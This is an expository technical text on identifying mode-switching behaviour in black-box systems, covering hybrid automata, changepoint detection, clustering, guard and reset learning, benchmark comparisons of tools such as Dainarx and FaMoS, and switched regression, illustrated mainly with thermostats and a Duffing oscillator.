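# Identifying mode-switching behaviour in black-box systems

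## What is a mode, and what does it mean to identify one from outside?

Some systems follow one rule for a while and then change to another. A refrigerator's compressor switches on and off, and a network device behaves differently once it has a connection. Identifying such behaviour from outside means working out, from a record of the system's inputs and outputs, which rules it follows and what makes it change from one to the next. The system is a black box, meaning that an observer can watch it, and perhaps query it, but cannot read its code or internal state. Control engineers call the problem hybrid system identification, because the systems combine continuous change with discrete jumps. Software engineers study a closely related problem called model learning.

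The usual first example is a thermostat. An observer records a room's temperature at regular intervals but can't see the heater's switch. The temperature alternately falls and rises. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) models such a thermostat. With the heater off, the temperature $x$ changes at a rate of $-0.1x$ degrees per unit of time; with the heater on, the rate is $5 - 0.1x$. The observer can't tell from a single reading of 20 degrees whether the heater is on, but a second reading soon afterwards is enough to tell, because at 20 degrees the room loses 2 degrees per unit of time with the heater off and gains 3 with it on.

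Each of these regimes is a mode, a period in which one fixed rule relates the system's inputs and past to its outputs. The log is a trace, a time-ordered record of inputs and outputs, though this one holds only an output. A guard is the condition that makes the system leave a mode, which in a thermostat is a temperature threshold. Dwell time is how long the system stays in a mode before switching. If the heater goes off at 22 degrees and on at 18, Henzinger's equations give dwell times of about 2.0 time units off and 1.3 on. A reset is a sudden change in a system variable when the mode switches. This thermostat has no reset because room temperature cannot jump, but a bouncing ball has one, since its velocity changes sign when it hits the floor.

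### The hybrid automaton

The formal model that holds all these pieces is the hybrid automaton. Published definitions vary a little. The one that Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Agnostic Inference of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems*, use suits identification well, because it separates what an observer can read from what an experimenter can set. It has six parts, $(Q, V, F, \mathit{Inv}, \mathit{Init}, T)$:

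- $Q$ is a finite set of modes. The thermostat has two, Off and On.
- $V$ is a finite set of continuous variables, divided into outputs and inputs. The thermostat has one output, the temperature $x$. A dial for the desired temperature would be an input.
- $F$ gives each mode its flow, the equation by which the outputs change: $\dot{x} = -0.1x$ in Off and $\dot{x} = 5 - 0.1x$ in On.
- $\mathit{Inv}$ gives each mode an invariant, the set of values the variables may take while the system stays there. Henzinger's thermostat has $x \geq 18$ in Off and $x \leq 22$ in On.
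- $\mathit{Init}$ lists the possible starting points. Here the heater starts off, at 20 degrees.
- $T$ is the set of transitions. Each consists of a source mode, a guard, a reset and a target mode. The transition from Off to On has the guard $x < 19$, the return has $x > 21$, and both leave $x$ as it was.

In Henzinger's version, a switch may happen whenever the guard holds and must happen before the invariant is violated. The heater may therefore come on at any point once the room is below 19 degrees and must come on by 18, so one automaton can generate many different traces. Yu and colleagues instead make every transition fire as soon as its guard holds, and let each mode admit all values. If a temperature log shows switches scattered between 18 and 19 degrees, that is ordinary behaviour under Henzinger's convention, but under Yu and colleagues' convention the scatter must come from noise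 or an unrecorded variable.

An execution of a hybrid automaton alternates between stretches of continuous change and instantaneous transitions. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) represents an execution as a sequence that lists the mode, the values of the variables and the dwelling time at each stage. A recorded trace contains only time stamps and the input and output values at those times. It does not include the mode labels or the exact times of the switches.

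### Simpler classes of model

Few applications need the whole apparatus. A switched system keeps the modes and drops the account of why they change. Mavridis and Johansson (2024), in *Real-time Hybrid System Identification with Online Deterministic Annealing*, write it in discrete time as

$$x_{t+1} = f_{\sigma_t}(x_t, u_t) + w_t, \qquad y_t = g_{\sigma_t}(x_t, u_t) + v_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the system's state, $u_t$ the input, $y_t$ the output, and $w_t$ and $v_t$ are noise. The signal $\sigma_t$ is a whole number from 1 to $s$ that names the active mode. For the thermostat it would simply be a list of offs and ons. When the state is out of sight, engineers often replace it with a window of recent outputs and inputs and predict the next output from those. With a linear formula in each mode, the result is a switched ARX model.

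In a piecewise affine system, the current state and input determine the active mode. Flat boundaries divide the space of states and inputs into convex regions that do not overlap, and each mode has its own region and its own affine rule, meaning linear plus a constant. A thermostat with a single threshold at 20 degrees fits this description. One that turns on at 18 and off at 22 does not, at least if temperature is the only variable, because either mode is possible between 18 and 22 and the regions would have to overlap. In a noise-free log, adding the previous reading as a variable fixes this because it shows whether the room was warming or cooling, but the model then needs more regions. Mavridis and Johansson note that, more generally, rewriting a piecewise affine system in terms of inputs and outputs alone can greatly increase the number of modes and parameters.

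In a timed automaton the only continuous variables are clocks, which advance at the same rate in every mode. Lee and Seshia describe a thermostat of this kind in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*. It has a single threshold of 20 degrees, but once on it stays on for at least 30 seconds, and once off it stays off for at least two minutes. Each switch sets the clock back to zero, which is a reset in the formal sense.

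A finite-state machine has no continuous variables of its own. It consists of a finite set of states, sets of possible inputs and outputs, a starting state, and an update function that maps the current state and input to the next state and an output. Lee and Seshia's version of the thermostat has the states "heating" and "cooling", takes the temperature as its input, and emits a signal only when the heater must change. In Henzinger's model, the system produces the temperature. Whether a quantity is an input or an output depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the system. If the boundary encloses only the control box, the room is outside the system and its temperature is an input.

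### Four things to find

In *Models and methods for hybrid system identification*, Moradvandi, Lindeboom and colleagues (2023) divide hybrid identification into two tasks: estimating the parameters of each submodel and determining the switching pattern. They point out that if the switching mechanism is known in advance, only ordinary system identification remains. For piecewise affine systems, *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis for Piecewise Affine Systems* (2025) lists three connected problems: finding the number of submodels, their parameters and the boundaries between them. It is useful to divide the work further, by asking how many modes there are, what rule each follows, when the system switched and what made it switch.

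The answers depend on one another. An observer who knew when the heater came on could split the log and fit a curve to each piece, and one who knew both curves could label each reading by the curve it follows. When neither is known, most methods label the observations and fit the local rules simultaneously or alternately, then reconstruct the boundaries, according to Mavridis and Johansson. Extra modes can always be made to fit a finite log at least as well, up to one mode per reading, so goodness of fit alone cannot determine the number of modes. That number also sets how many unknown parameters the problem has.

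Finding what made the system switch is harder than finding when it did, partly because few readings are informative about the cause. If the thermostat runs between 18 and 22 degrees and the log has ten readings per unit of time, a full cycle yields about 33 readings but only two switches. Nearly all the readings therefore help to estimate the flows, while very few help to estimate the guards. The readings also don't usually fall exactly on a switch. Near 18 degrees the room cools by about 0.18 degrees between readings, so the readings on either side of the switch only bracket the threshold. An observer can extend the two fitted curves to the point where they meet, but this works only if no reset intervened.

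Lee, Marinho and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning for Nonlinear PieceWise Smooth Hybrid Systems*, met the same difficulty with a simulated bouncing ball. A sample almost never falls at the exact instant of a bounce, and each cycle contains one bounce among many samples of smooth flight. They interpolated between the real transition points to generate enough synthetic ones to learn from. They also compared their method with one that learned several modes but assumed that switching did not depend on the ball's position or speed. That method gave wrong predictions just after a bounce, where the guard and the reset matter most. The evidence comes from simulations of simple systems, so it illustrates the problem better than it measures its severity in practice.

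More data of the same kind would not always help, because different guards can produce identical logs. For example, a log might begin when a thermostat turns the heater off at 22 degrees. The room cools to 18 in 2.007 units of time, warms to 22 in another 1.335, and repeats. A timer that ignores temperature and leaves the heater off for 2.007 units and on for 1.335 would produce the same switching times and flows, even though its guard is on a clock rather than on temperature. Telling the two devices apart requires disturbing the room. If someone opens a window, the thermostat switches early, at 18 degrees, while the timer switches at its scheduled time, when the room is colder. The switching times in one trace therefore don't fully identify a guard, which also determines what the system would do in conditions the trace may never contain.

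Many things can cause a switch, too. Moradvandi and colleagues list the system's state, events, time, outside signals and chance. A cause missing from the record, such as a resident turning the heater on by hand, will look like chance.

### Levels of access

What an observer can learn about a system depends on what the observer may do. The most limited observer has only a set of recorded traces, and inferring a model from them is called passive learning. According to Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019) in *Model Learning*, its main weakness is that the learned model will be wrong about any behaviour missing from the log, as with the window that nobody opened. Passive learning can still use traces from a system that was deliberately disturbed. The traces that Yu and colleagues use include controlled inputs, such as an external driving force on an oscillator, but their algorithm cannot request a different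 force based on the results.

An observer who can choose the inputs can do active learning, using each response to guide the next experiment. For example, someone who can warm or cool a thermostat's sensor doesn't have to wait for the weather to change. In software, active learning usually alternates between trying particular input sequences and checking a proposed model against the system. Ali and colleagues explain that a finite number of tests cannot make this check conclusive unless the tester can assume a limit on how many states the system has.

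An observer may also be able to restart the system, returning it to a known initial condition. (Software engineers also call this a reset, but it is unrelated to the resets on a hybrid automaton's transitions.) The original theory of active learning assumed that queries are independent, and *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) notes that in practice this often means restarting the system before each one. Without a restart, each experiment begins in whatever mode the last one ended in, and if the system enters a mode it can never leave, the observer can no longer study the others.

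The last kind of access applies to systems whose outputs are partly random. An observer may see only the output, or may also see the probability the system assigned to it. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) calls access to both grey-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also classes log-probabilities as grey-box, because they let evaluators estimate a distribution directly instead of sampling from it. For example, if a device answers "yes" 70% of the time in one mode and 72% in another, an observer who sees only the answers needs several thousand from each mode to tell them apart, while an observer who sees the probabilities can do so at once.

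Access to probabilities can also change what is computationally feasible. A hidden Markov model has an unseen state that moves at random among a few values, each of which produces outputs with its own probabilities. These models are hard to learn from samples, but *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) reports that a classic query algorithm can learn any of them efficiently if it can ask for exact conditional probabilities. Real interfaces may round or withhold these probabilities, so the result describes a favourable case.

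### Persistent modes and input-dependent responses

Lee and Seshia define a system's state as an encoding of everything in the past that affects how it reacts to current or future inputs. By that definition, some systems that appear to switch have effectively no state. One example is the control box alone, with temperature as its input and the heater signal as its output, when it has one threshold at 20 degrees and no minimum times. It turns the heater on below the threshold and off above it, so its output changes abruptly but depends only on the present temperature.

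The box that turns on at 18 and off at 22 behaves differently. At 20 degrees, the heater is on if the room was last at 18 and off if it was last at 22. Engineers call this hysteresis, and they use it to stop the heater from flickering on and off around a single threshold. The heater stays on after the room warms above 18, and can stay on indefinitely if the temperature hovers between the two thresholds, so no fixed window of recent readings is always long enough to reveal the mode.

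An experimenter can test for the difference by using pairs of input histories that differ early on but end in the same way. If the system's final output is the same within every such pair, its response depends only on the current input, or on a recent window of inputs if the shared ending has to be longer than one step. If any pair leads to different outputs, the system has carried something over from the earlier inputs. To look for a persistent mode, the experimenter applies the suspected trigger, withdraws it, and compares what follows with a run in which the trigger never occurred. Restarting the system before each run lets both runs begin from the same condition.

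A sudden change in behaviour does not establish that a box has modes, since the one-threshold box flips as suddenly as the other. An after-effect is not enough either. A room stays warm for a time after its heater goes off, but its temperature falls continuously under a single rule, whereas a mode has its own rule, which applies until a guard ends it. The experimenter must also make sure that the trigger is no longer present. A language-model agent often receives the earlier conversation again at every step, so a phrase from the start may still be part of its current input.

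A persistent mode can end because an input crosses a threshold or because a clock reaches a set time. Lee and Seshia show that if the temperature signal runs at half speed, the outputs of the hysteresis thermostat also run at half speed and otherwise stay the same. A thermostat with minimum on and off times lacks this property, because its clock does not slow down with the input. An observer outside the box can therefore distinguish a threshold guard from a clock guard by replaying one temperature pattern at several speeds.

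If a system's response depends only on the current input, an experimenter can test inputs in any order and tabulate the results. When the system has a persistent mode, the order of the tests can affect the results. A tester who tries 20 degrees only after warming the sensor from 18 will always find the heater on, and repeating the trial won't reveal that the heater can also be off at 20 degrees.

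## How is a hybrid automaton recovered from recorded traces?

Most methods for learning a hybrid automaton are passive, and most follow the same steps. They cut each trace wherever the rule seems to change, group the pieces that seem to share a rule, and fit one equation to each group, which becomes a mode. They then use the cuts to work out what triggers each switch and whether any variable jumps when it happens. With a thermostat log, this means cutting the temperature curve wherever it changes direction, sorting the pieces into heating and cooling, fitting an equation to each group, and looking at the temperatures at the cuts.

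Errors in the early steps carry through to the final automaton. If a method misses a cut, one piece contains data from two modes, and grouping cannot separate them. The methods therefore differ most in how they cut and group. Dainarx, a tool developed by Yu and colleagues, uses the same test to cut and group, checking whether a single equation can reproduce the data.

Their worked example is a Duffing oscillator, a mass that vibrates on a nonlinear spring while an outside force $u$ pushes it back and forth. It has a mode with high damping and a mode with low damping:

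$$\ddot{x} = u - 0.5\dot{x} + x - 1.5x^3, \qquad \ddot{x} = u - 0.2\dot{x} + x - 0.5x^3.$$

One switch happens when the mass comes within 0.8 of the centre ($x^2 \leq 0.64$), and the other when it gets 1.2 away ($x^2 \geq 1.44$). Each switch also applies a reset that reduces the mass's speed by 5%. Yu and colleagues simulated ten traces of 10,000 points each, using nine for learning and one for testing. The traces contain the position and the force but not the speed.

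### Fitting one rule

Dainarx describes each mode with a NARX model, an equation that predicts the next output from recent outputs and the current input. The user supplies a template for it:

$$x[\tau] = \sum_{i=1}^{\alpha} a_i \circ f_i\big(x[\tau-1],\dots,x[\tau-k],u[\tau]\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} B_i\,x[\tau-i] + B_{k+1}u[\tau] + c.$$

The order $k$ is the number of past readings that the equation uses. The functions $f_i$ are nonlinear terms that the user chooses, and the symbol $\circ$ means multiplication component by component. The coefficients $a_i$, $B_i$ and $c$ are unknown and differ from mode to mode. For the Duffing oscillator, the template has order 2 and the nonlinear terms $x^3[\tau-1]$ and $x^3[\tau-2]$.

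Although the equation can be nonlinear in the readings, it is linear in the unknown coefficients, so ordinary least squares can find them. For each output $i$, Dainarx puts the observed values in a row $O_i$ and the corresponding values of the template's terms in a matrix $D_i$, then chooses the row of coefficients $\Lambda_i$ that minimises

$$\lVert O_i - \Lambda_i D_i \rVert_2 .$$

The template is an exact fit to the data if and only if this minimum is zero for every output. Computer arithmetic introduces small errors, so the program accepts a residual of up to $10^{-6}$ times the sampling interval times the largest magnitude in the data.

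For Henzinger's thermostat, read every 0.1 units of time, the fit finds that the temperature follows $x[\tau] = 0.990\,x[\tau-1]$ while the heater is off and $x[\tau] = 0.990\,x[\tau-1] + 0.498$ while it is on. A first-order template with two unknowns, a slope and a constant, can express both rules. Three consecutive readings give only two equations, which some slope and constant will satisfy whatever the heater did. It takes a fourth reading to contradict the fit. In general, the test can reveal a switch only when the readings give more equations than the template has unknown coefficients.

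### Where to cut a trace

Yu and colleagues define a changepoint as the first reading that no version of the template can fit together with the rest of the current segment. That reading begins the next segment. To find changepoints, Dainarx slides a short window along the trace one reading at a time. When no version of the template fits the window, the program marks the newest reading as a changepoint and moves the window past it. In the thermostat log, the template fits a window of cooling readings until the heater comes on. The next reading is up to half a degree warmer than the cooling rule predicts, so no single slope and constant can fit the whole window.

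Yu and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right changepoints except when the template cannot express one of the rules, when two switches are closer together than the window length, or when neighbouring windows each fit with different coefficients, so that the change between them is missed. The program checks every finished segment and discards any that a single rule cannot fit, so very rapid switching can disappear from the training data. In the Duffing example, the nine traces yielded 155 segments.

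Other methods look for changes in the shape of the signal. Gurung, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Learning nonlinear hybrid automata from input—output time-series data*, describe a method, known as LearnHA, that estimates the slope at each reading twice, from the readings before it and from the readings after it. If the two estimates $u$ and $v$ differ by too much, the reading is a candidate changepoint. The measure is the relative difference

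$$\frac{\lVert u - v\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert + \lVert v\rVert},$$

and the user sets the threshold. When the thermostat's heater comes on at 18 degrees, the slope changes from $-1.8$ to $3.2$, which gives a relative difference of 1, the highest possible value. A 5% loss of speed like the Duffing oscillator's gives only 0.026. A threshold of 0.05 would miss it. Lowering the threshold makes the method more sensitive to noise, because a slope estimate divides small differences between readings by the sampling interval. At ten times the sampling rate, the same measurement error has ten times the effect on the slope.

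*FaMoS* (Plambeck, Bracht et al., 2024) compares the stretch of signal just before each reading with the stretch just after it. It shifts both stretches to start at zero, adds up the differences between them, and places changepoints where the total peaks. It then repeats the comparison on the signal's derivatives. This works well for a thermostat, whose temperature turns sharply. At the crest of a smooth oscillation, however, the signal rises before the reading and falls after it, so the total can peak without a switch. A real switch can also barely change the signal's shape. For example, if the damping changes while a mass is moving slowly, its path hardly bends, because the damping force is proportional to speed.

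When Yu and colleagues ran FaMoS on a simulated control system with four modes, it reported false switches at sharp bends in the curve and missed real ones where the curve passed smoothly from one mode to the next. They had turned off a feature that removes doubtful changepoints after clustering, because it also removed real ones, so their comparison covers only the initial cuts.

### Which segments belong together

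Dainarx groups segments with the same fitting test. It sorts them so that one choice of coefficients fits every segment in a group and no groups can be combined further. The 155 Duffing segments fell into two groups, the correct number. A stricter option groups segments only if they also need equations of the same order, because one flexible equation can sometimes fit segments from different modes.

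FaMoS and LearnHA instead compare the segments' shapes using dynamic time warping, which stretches two curves to align them as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Shape is an unreliable guide to the underlying rule. With the heater off, a room at 30 degrees cools at 3 degrees per unit of time and a room at 18 degrees cools at 1.8, although both obey the same equation. When Yu and colleagues gave FaMoS the true switching points of their control system, it grouped the first and second segments because they looked alike, although different rules produced them. It also separated the first segment from the fifth, which came from the same mode but had a different shape. Dainarx grouped all five correctly.

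The choice of threshold also matters for grouping. FaMoS sets each segment's similarity threshold by multiplying the distance to its closest match by a factor greater than one. Every segment therefore gets at least one partner, unless a separate upper limit prevents this, and a mode that the system visited only once can end up in another mode's group. An optional second stage compares the fitted equations and merges groups whose equations agree. In Plambeck and colleagues' own tests on a heating system with a variable input, comparing shapes alone produced 64 wrong assignments, and the second stage removed all of them. This result also favours comparing equations over comparing shapes. However, the second stage raised the clustering time from 4.2 to 194.8 seconds on the eight-mode tank described below.

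Once the groups are settled, Dainarx runs least squares again on all the segments in each group. For the Duffing oscillator this gave, with rounded coefficients,

$$x[\tau] = 2x[\tau-1] - x[\tau-2] - 1.5\times10^{-6}\,x^3[\tau-1] + 10^{-7}u[\tau]$$

in one mode and the same equation with a cubic coefficient of $5\times10^{-7}$ in the other. The first two terms continue the motion at its present speed, and the others bend it. The cubic coefficients are in the ratio of three to one, as they are in the original equations.

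### Learning guards and resets

Every reading now has a mode label, so learning a guard becomes a classification problem. For a possible switch from mode $q$ to mode $q'$, Dainarx collects two sets of readings. If $\xi_j(\tau)$ is the reading at step $\tau$ of trace $j$, and $M_j(\tau)$ is its mode, the sets are

$$(q,q')^+ = \{\xi_j(\tau) : M_j(\tau)=q,\ M_j(\tau+1)=q'\},$$
$$(q,q')^- = \{\xi_j(\tau) : M_j(\tau)=q,\ M_j(\tau+1)\neq q'\}.$$

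The positive set holds the last reading before each switch to $q'$. The negative set holds every other reading in $q$, including those just before a switch to a third mode. A support vector machine then separates the two sets with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. It can draw curved boundaries by first transforming the data with a kernel.

In the thermostat log, the positive examples for turning the heater on are temperatures between 18 and about 18.18 degrees, so the boundary is near 18.18. That boundary is right for predicting whether the heater will be on at the next reading, but it differs slightly from the device's threshold, and the difference grows as readings become less frequent.

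The positive set is also much smaller than the negative set. The 155 Duffing segments came from nine traces, so the 90,000 readings contained only 146 switches from which to learn two guards. If a switch from $q$ to $q'$ never occurs in the data, its positive set is empty and the learned automaton has no such transition.

The classifier can use only the recorded inputs and outputs. From a log of the fixed timer in the earlier example, it would learn temperature guards, because the time since the last switch is not one of those variables.

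FaMoS learns its transitions with a decision tree, which predicts the next mode by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the current mode and the variables. For a simple heating system, the tree that Plambeck and colleagues obtained contained the thresholds 20.2 and 24.75 degrees. An investigator can read such a guard directly from the tree. A support vector machine with a curved boundary may predict just as well, but it doesn't provide a simple statement of what triggers the switch.

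To find a reset in a first-order system, a method can compare the values just before each switch with those just after it and fit a linear formula to the pairs. Gurung and colleagues also let the user annotate what is already known about how a variable behaves at a switch. The Duffing oscillator needs a different approach because its reset changes the speed, which the traces do not contain. Dainarx instead learns how the reset affects the next readings. It fits one equation that predicts the first reading after a switch from the last two before it, and another that predicts the second reading from the last one before the switch and the first one after. The new mode's ordinary equation predicts the readings that follow.

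This approach assumes that the reset is linear. Yu and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that it will recover the right resets for linear systems if the sampling rate is high enough. They don't expect a similar guarantee for nonlinear systems.

The finished Duffing model matched the test trace very closely, with a maximum error of 0.0003 and an average error of 0.000028. For scale, the system switches at distances of 0.8 and 1.2 from the centre. But the result comes from a single noise-free test trace, and the template already contained the right kind of nonlinear term.

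### When the readings are noisy

A test that requires an exact fit fails on noisy readings, because no equation fits them exactly. Kochdumper, Foughali and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Identification of Hybrid Automata from Noisy Data*, argue that most earlier methods assume clean data from a simulator and perform poorly on measurements from real systems. Their method, which Yu and colleagues call RIHAND, identifies the dynamics in small local sets of data and clusters those local models, so it does not have to start by finding the exact moment of each switch. It then uses a decision tree to divide the state space into regions according to which dynamics apply, and converts the tree into a hybrid automaton.

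Ordinary decision trees work best when each region belongs to one class, but a thermostat with separate on and off thresholds can be in either mode between them. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore modified the score the tree uses to choose its divisions so that it allows for several modes in the same region. Their method also adjusts the complexity of the local models automatically, so the user has fewer settings to tune. They tested it on 19 benchmarks and report that it performs well on clean data and copes with noise in both the system's motion and the measurements.

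Yu and colleagues adapted Dainarx to noise in two ways. The first is to keep only every $d$-th reading when looking for changepoints, which makes the effect of a switch larger relative to the noise. In the thermostat, turning the heater on makes a difference of only 0.5 degrees after 0.1 units of time, but 4.8 degrees after a full unit. If the sensor is typically wrong by 0.3 degrees, the larger difference is much easier to see. But the heater stays on for only about 1.3 units at a time, so readings one unit apart would leave just one or two in each heating period. The user must choose $d$, so in noisy conditions Dainarx also depends on a setting that needs tuning.

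The other change is to the fitting method. Random disturbances to the system's motion average out over many readings, but measurement errors bias the estimated coefficients because the equation predicts each reading from past readings that contain those errors. For linear models, Dainarx therefore switches to total least squares, which allows for errors in the past readings as well as in the predicted one. That technique does not extend to nonlinear models, so Yu and colleagues keep ordinary least squares there and accept some bias.

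Dainarx followed the noisy traces more closely than RIHAND on nine of 14 simulated systems, and it was closer to the underlying noise-free traces on eight. The counts differ because of the bouncing ball, where Dainarx matched the noisy data slightly better than RIHAND but was about twice as far from the true motion, which suggests that it had fitted some of the noise. Neither method is clearly more accurate on these results, although Dainarx was faster on every system.

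### Segmenting and fitting together

The standard sequence cuts the traces before learning the rules, although each step depends on the other. *One-Shot Learning in Hybrid System Identification* (Plambeck, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing both at once by searching for the smallest number of rules that can fit all the traces to within a chosen error $\epsilon$.

The algorithm starts at the beginning of one trace and fits a rule to a short stretch. It lengthens the stretch and refits until the error exceeds $\epsilon$. It then applies the rule to all the traces, finds every part that the rule predicts accurately enough, and refits the rule on all of those parts together. It removes them from the data and starts again on what is left. Because it groups segments by whether the same rule predicts them, it doesn't have to compare their shapes. With a thermostat log that starts with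 the heater off, the algorithm would learn the cooling rule from the first stretch and remove every cooling period. In a second round, it would learn the heating rule from the periods that remain.

On a simulated bouncing ball, the one-shot method correctly found a single rule, since the ball is in free fall between bounces. FaMoS cut the same trace at two bounces and produced three similar rules because it did not detect that the three segments shared the same dynamics. Its prediction error was slightly lower, but the figures are not directly comparable because FaMoS normalises its data first. The one-shot method also recovered all three pieces of a simple piecewise linear function.

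Both examples are very simple, and the algorithm does not guarantee the smallest possible number of rules. The result also depends on the tolerance $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is too large, one rule may cover data from two modes that behave alike, and if it is too small, noise may cause the algorithm to produce extra modes. Plambeck and colleagues leave the final steps of the usual sequence, identifying guards and resets, to later work, so in the bouncing-ball example the bounces appear only as brief spikes in the error.

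HySynth, a tool that builds hybrid automata from time series, takes a tolerance $\epsilon$ and returns an automaton guaranteed to contain trajectories within that distance of the data. The guarantee covers only the recorded behaviour, so the automaton may also contain trajectories that the real system would never follow.

### Results on benchmark systems

Yu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing four methods on noise-free data from 27 simulated systems. For each system, they used nine traces for learning and six for testing. They measured changepoint error with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between any switch in the true or estimated list and the nearest switch in the other list. The table gives this error in seconds for six of the systems.

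| System | Modes | LearnHA | FaMoS | RIHAND | Dainarx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple heating | 2 | 0.040 | 0.440 | 0.860 | 0.020 |
| Multi-room heating | 4 | 2.975 | 0.060 | 0.840 | 0.035 |
| Cell model | 4 | 0.010 | 29.280 | 95.180 | 0.010 |
| Eight-mode tank | 8 | 3.635 | 1.635 | 2.670 | 0.095 |
| Twelve-mode tank | 12 | 3.215 | 1.470 | 12.480 | 0.095 |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | not run | not run | 1.503 | 0.001 |

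Dainarx had or tied for the lowest error on all 19 linear systems, and it beat RIHAND on the eight nonlinear ones. It processed 21 of the 27 systems in about five seconds or less. The other methods' errors varied widely between systems. LearnHA tied with Dainarx on the cell model but was off by nearly three seconds on multi-room heating, where FaMoS did well.

The Hausdorff distance measures only the largest gap, so a single missed or falsely detected switch can account for the entire error. An error of 1.635 seconds on the eight-mode tank therefore doesn't mean that FaMoS misplaced every switch by that much. It could still matter for the learned model. In the original FaMoS tests, a trace from this tank contained 18 switches in about 20 seconds, roughly one per second, so on similar traces an error of that size would exceed a typical dwell time.

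FaMoS also did better in its original tests, where Plambeck and colleagues report that it found the changepoints correctly on all five of their systems, including this tank. They had tuned its settings for each system, varying one at a time until they reached a local optimum. Yu and colleagues say they tuned the competing methods too, so the disagreement suggests that the results depend heavily on the details of the tuning and the traces. Someone studying a real black box would have no list of true switches to tune against.

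The benchmarks share several features that make identification easier. The investigators know which variables matter and record all of them, apart from derivatives such as speed. Most systems have two to four modes and no more than four output variables. The only system with more outputs, a biological model with nine, took Dainarx 27 seconds, the longest of any system. All 27 benchmarks are simulations sampled at regular intervals, and a computer added the noise in the noisy tests.

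The user also supplies the template. Yu and colleagues chose its terms by inspecting the data or using knowledge of the physics. They added a cubic term for the Duffing oscillator after noticing that its period gradually increased, and a sine term for a system they expected to behave like a pendulum. They report that the results are not very sensitive to the exact choice, but list the need for prior knowledge as a limitation. These benchmarks give little indication of how well the methods would work on a system whose variables and equations are both unknown.

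### Learning from counterexamples

All the methods so far use the traces they are given. An active learner can request new ones where its model is likely to be wrong. *Learning switched systems from simulation experiments* (Kundu, 2019) applies this idea to systems in which an automaton limits the order of the modes, as a gearbox might allow a change from first gear to second but not from first to fourth. The method uses linear algebra to find each mode's polynomial rule, and a modified version of L\*, a standard algorithm for learning automata through queries, to find which changes are allowed. It works with grey-box simulation models, which give the learner more access than a true black box would.

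Dayekh, Basset and Dang (2024), in *Active Learning of Switched Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, study systems whose current state determines the active mode. Their learner starts with a provisional model and searches for a counterexample, a trajectory on which the model and the real system diverge. It splits the system's true trajectory into segments and processes them one at a time, updating the learned rules whenever they don't fit a segment. The user does not need to specify the number of modes in advance. The learner then updates the regions in which each mode applies using multinomial logistic regression, a classifier that estimates the probability of each mode at each point. It can repeat the search with the improved model.

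A thermostat with a single threshold at 20 degrees shows how searching for trajectories that contradict the model helps. If the first log starts at 30 degrees and ends at 21, it contains only cooling, and a passive method would learn a model with one mode. A search that tried starting at 15 degrees would find that the model predicts further cooling while the real room warms up. That trajectory would reveal the heating mode and show that it applies at lower temperatures. More trajectories starting between 15 and 21 degrees would then narrow down the threshold.

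Dayekh and colleagues demonstrate the method on several examples, including one with 20 modes, more than any system in Yu and colleagues' comparison. The method requires the state alone to determine the mode, so it does not cover a thermostat with separate on and off thresholds if temperature is the only variable. The search for counterexamples is also approximate, so even if it finds none, the system may have another mode in a region the search did not reach.

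## How are modes inferred when switching looks random?

The methods above look for a guard among the recorded variables. When the cause of the switches wasn't recorded and they look random, an investigator can still work out which mode was active at each moment and what rule that mode followed, without identifying the cause.

The basic model for this is switched regression:

$$y_t = \theta_{s(t)}\cdot x_t + e_t .$$

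Here $y_t$ is the output, $x_t$ is a list of known quantities, $e_t$ is noise and $s(t)$ is the index of the active mode. Each mode has its own list of coefficients $\theta$. If $x_t$ contains recent outputs and inputs, this is the switched ARX model. For the thermostat, $x_t$ contains the previous temperature and the constant 1. The investigator knows $y_t$ and $x_t$ and must find the coefficients and the mode sequence.

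### Alternating between labels and rules

As with the thermostat log, the modes are easy to find from the coefficients, and vice versa. Lauer (2015) points out in *On the complexity of switching linear regression* that when the modes are known, the problem splits into one ordinary linear regression per mode. When the coefficients are known, each reading can be assigned to the mode that predicts it best. When both are unknown, an investigator could in principle try every labelling, but 100 readings and two modes allow $2^{100}$ of them, or about $10^{30}$, and the problem is NP-hard in general.

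Many methods therefore alternate. They start from a guess, label each reading with the mode that fits it best, refit each mode's rule to its readings, and repeat until the labels stop changing. Neither step can increase the total error, so the error levels off, though not necessarily at its lowest possible value. *Learning Hybrid Dynamics via Convex Optimizations* (Iwasaki, Teng and colleagues, 2025) proves that when its own alternating method converges to a solution, neither the labels nor the rules can be improved while the other is held fixed, though a different combination of the two may still fit better.

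For example, suppose a heater has three settings that draw 0, 10 and 12 units of power, and a slightly noisy meter records equal numbers of readings at $-0.1$, $0.1$, 10 and 12. If the initial guess for the levels is $-0.1$, $0.1$ and 11, each reading is already grouped with its nearest level and each level is already the average of its group, so nothing changes. The method has split the "off" setting in two and merged the other two settings.

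The usual remedy is to run the method from several random starting points and keep the best result. In a simulation of a two-mode system, *Direct identification of continuous-time linear switched state-space models* (2022) reports an alternating method that started from a random mode sequence and ended with 98.25% of the labels correct. However, *Incremental Seeded EM Algorithm for Clusterwise Linear Regression* (2025), which studies the same kind of regression without the time order, found that the gains from extra restarts taper off quickly as the space of possible solutions grows.

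### Multiplying the mode equations

The algebraic method avoids labels altogether. Suppose that there are two modes and no noise, and that the output is either $y = ax$ or $y = bx$. At every reading one of the two equations holds, so their product is zero whichever mode is active:

$$(y-ax)(y-bx) = y^2-(a+b)\,xy+ab\,x^2 = 0 .$$

This equation is linear in the two unknowns $a+b$ and $ab$, so linear algebra can find them. For example, the readings $(x,y)=(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$ give $a+b=1$ and $ab=-2$. The slopes are the roots of $z^2-z-2$, which are 2 and $-1$. The investigator does not have to decide which mode produced each reading. However, the data must include readings from both modes, because two readings from the same mode, such as $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, give the same equation twice.

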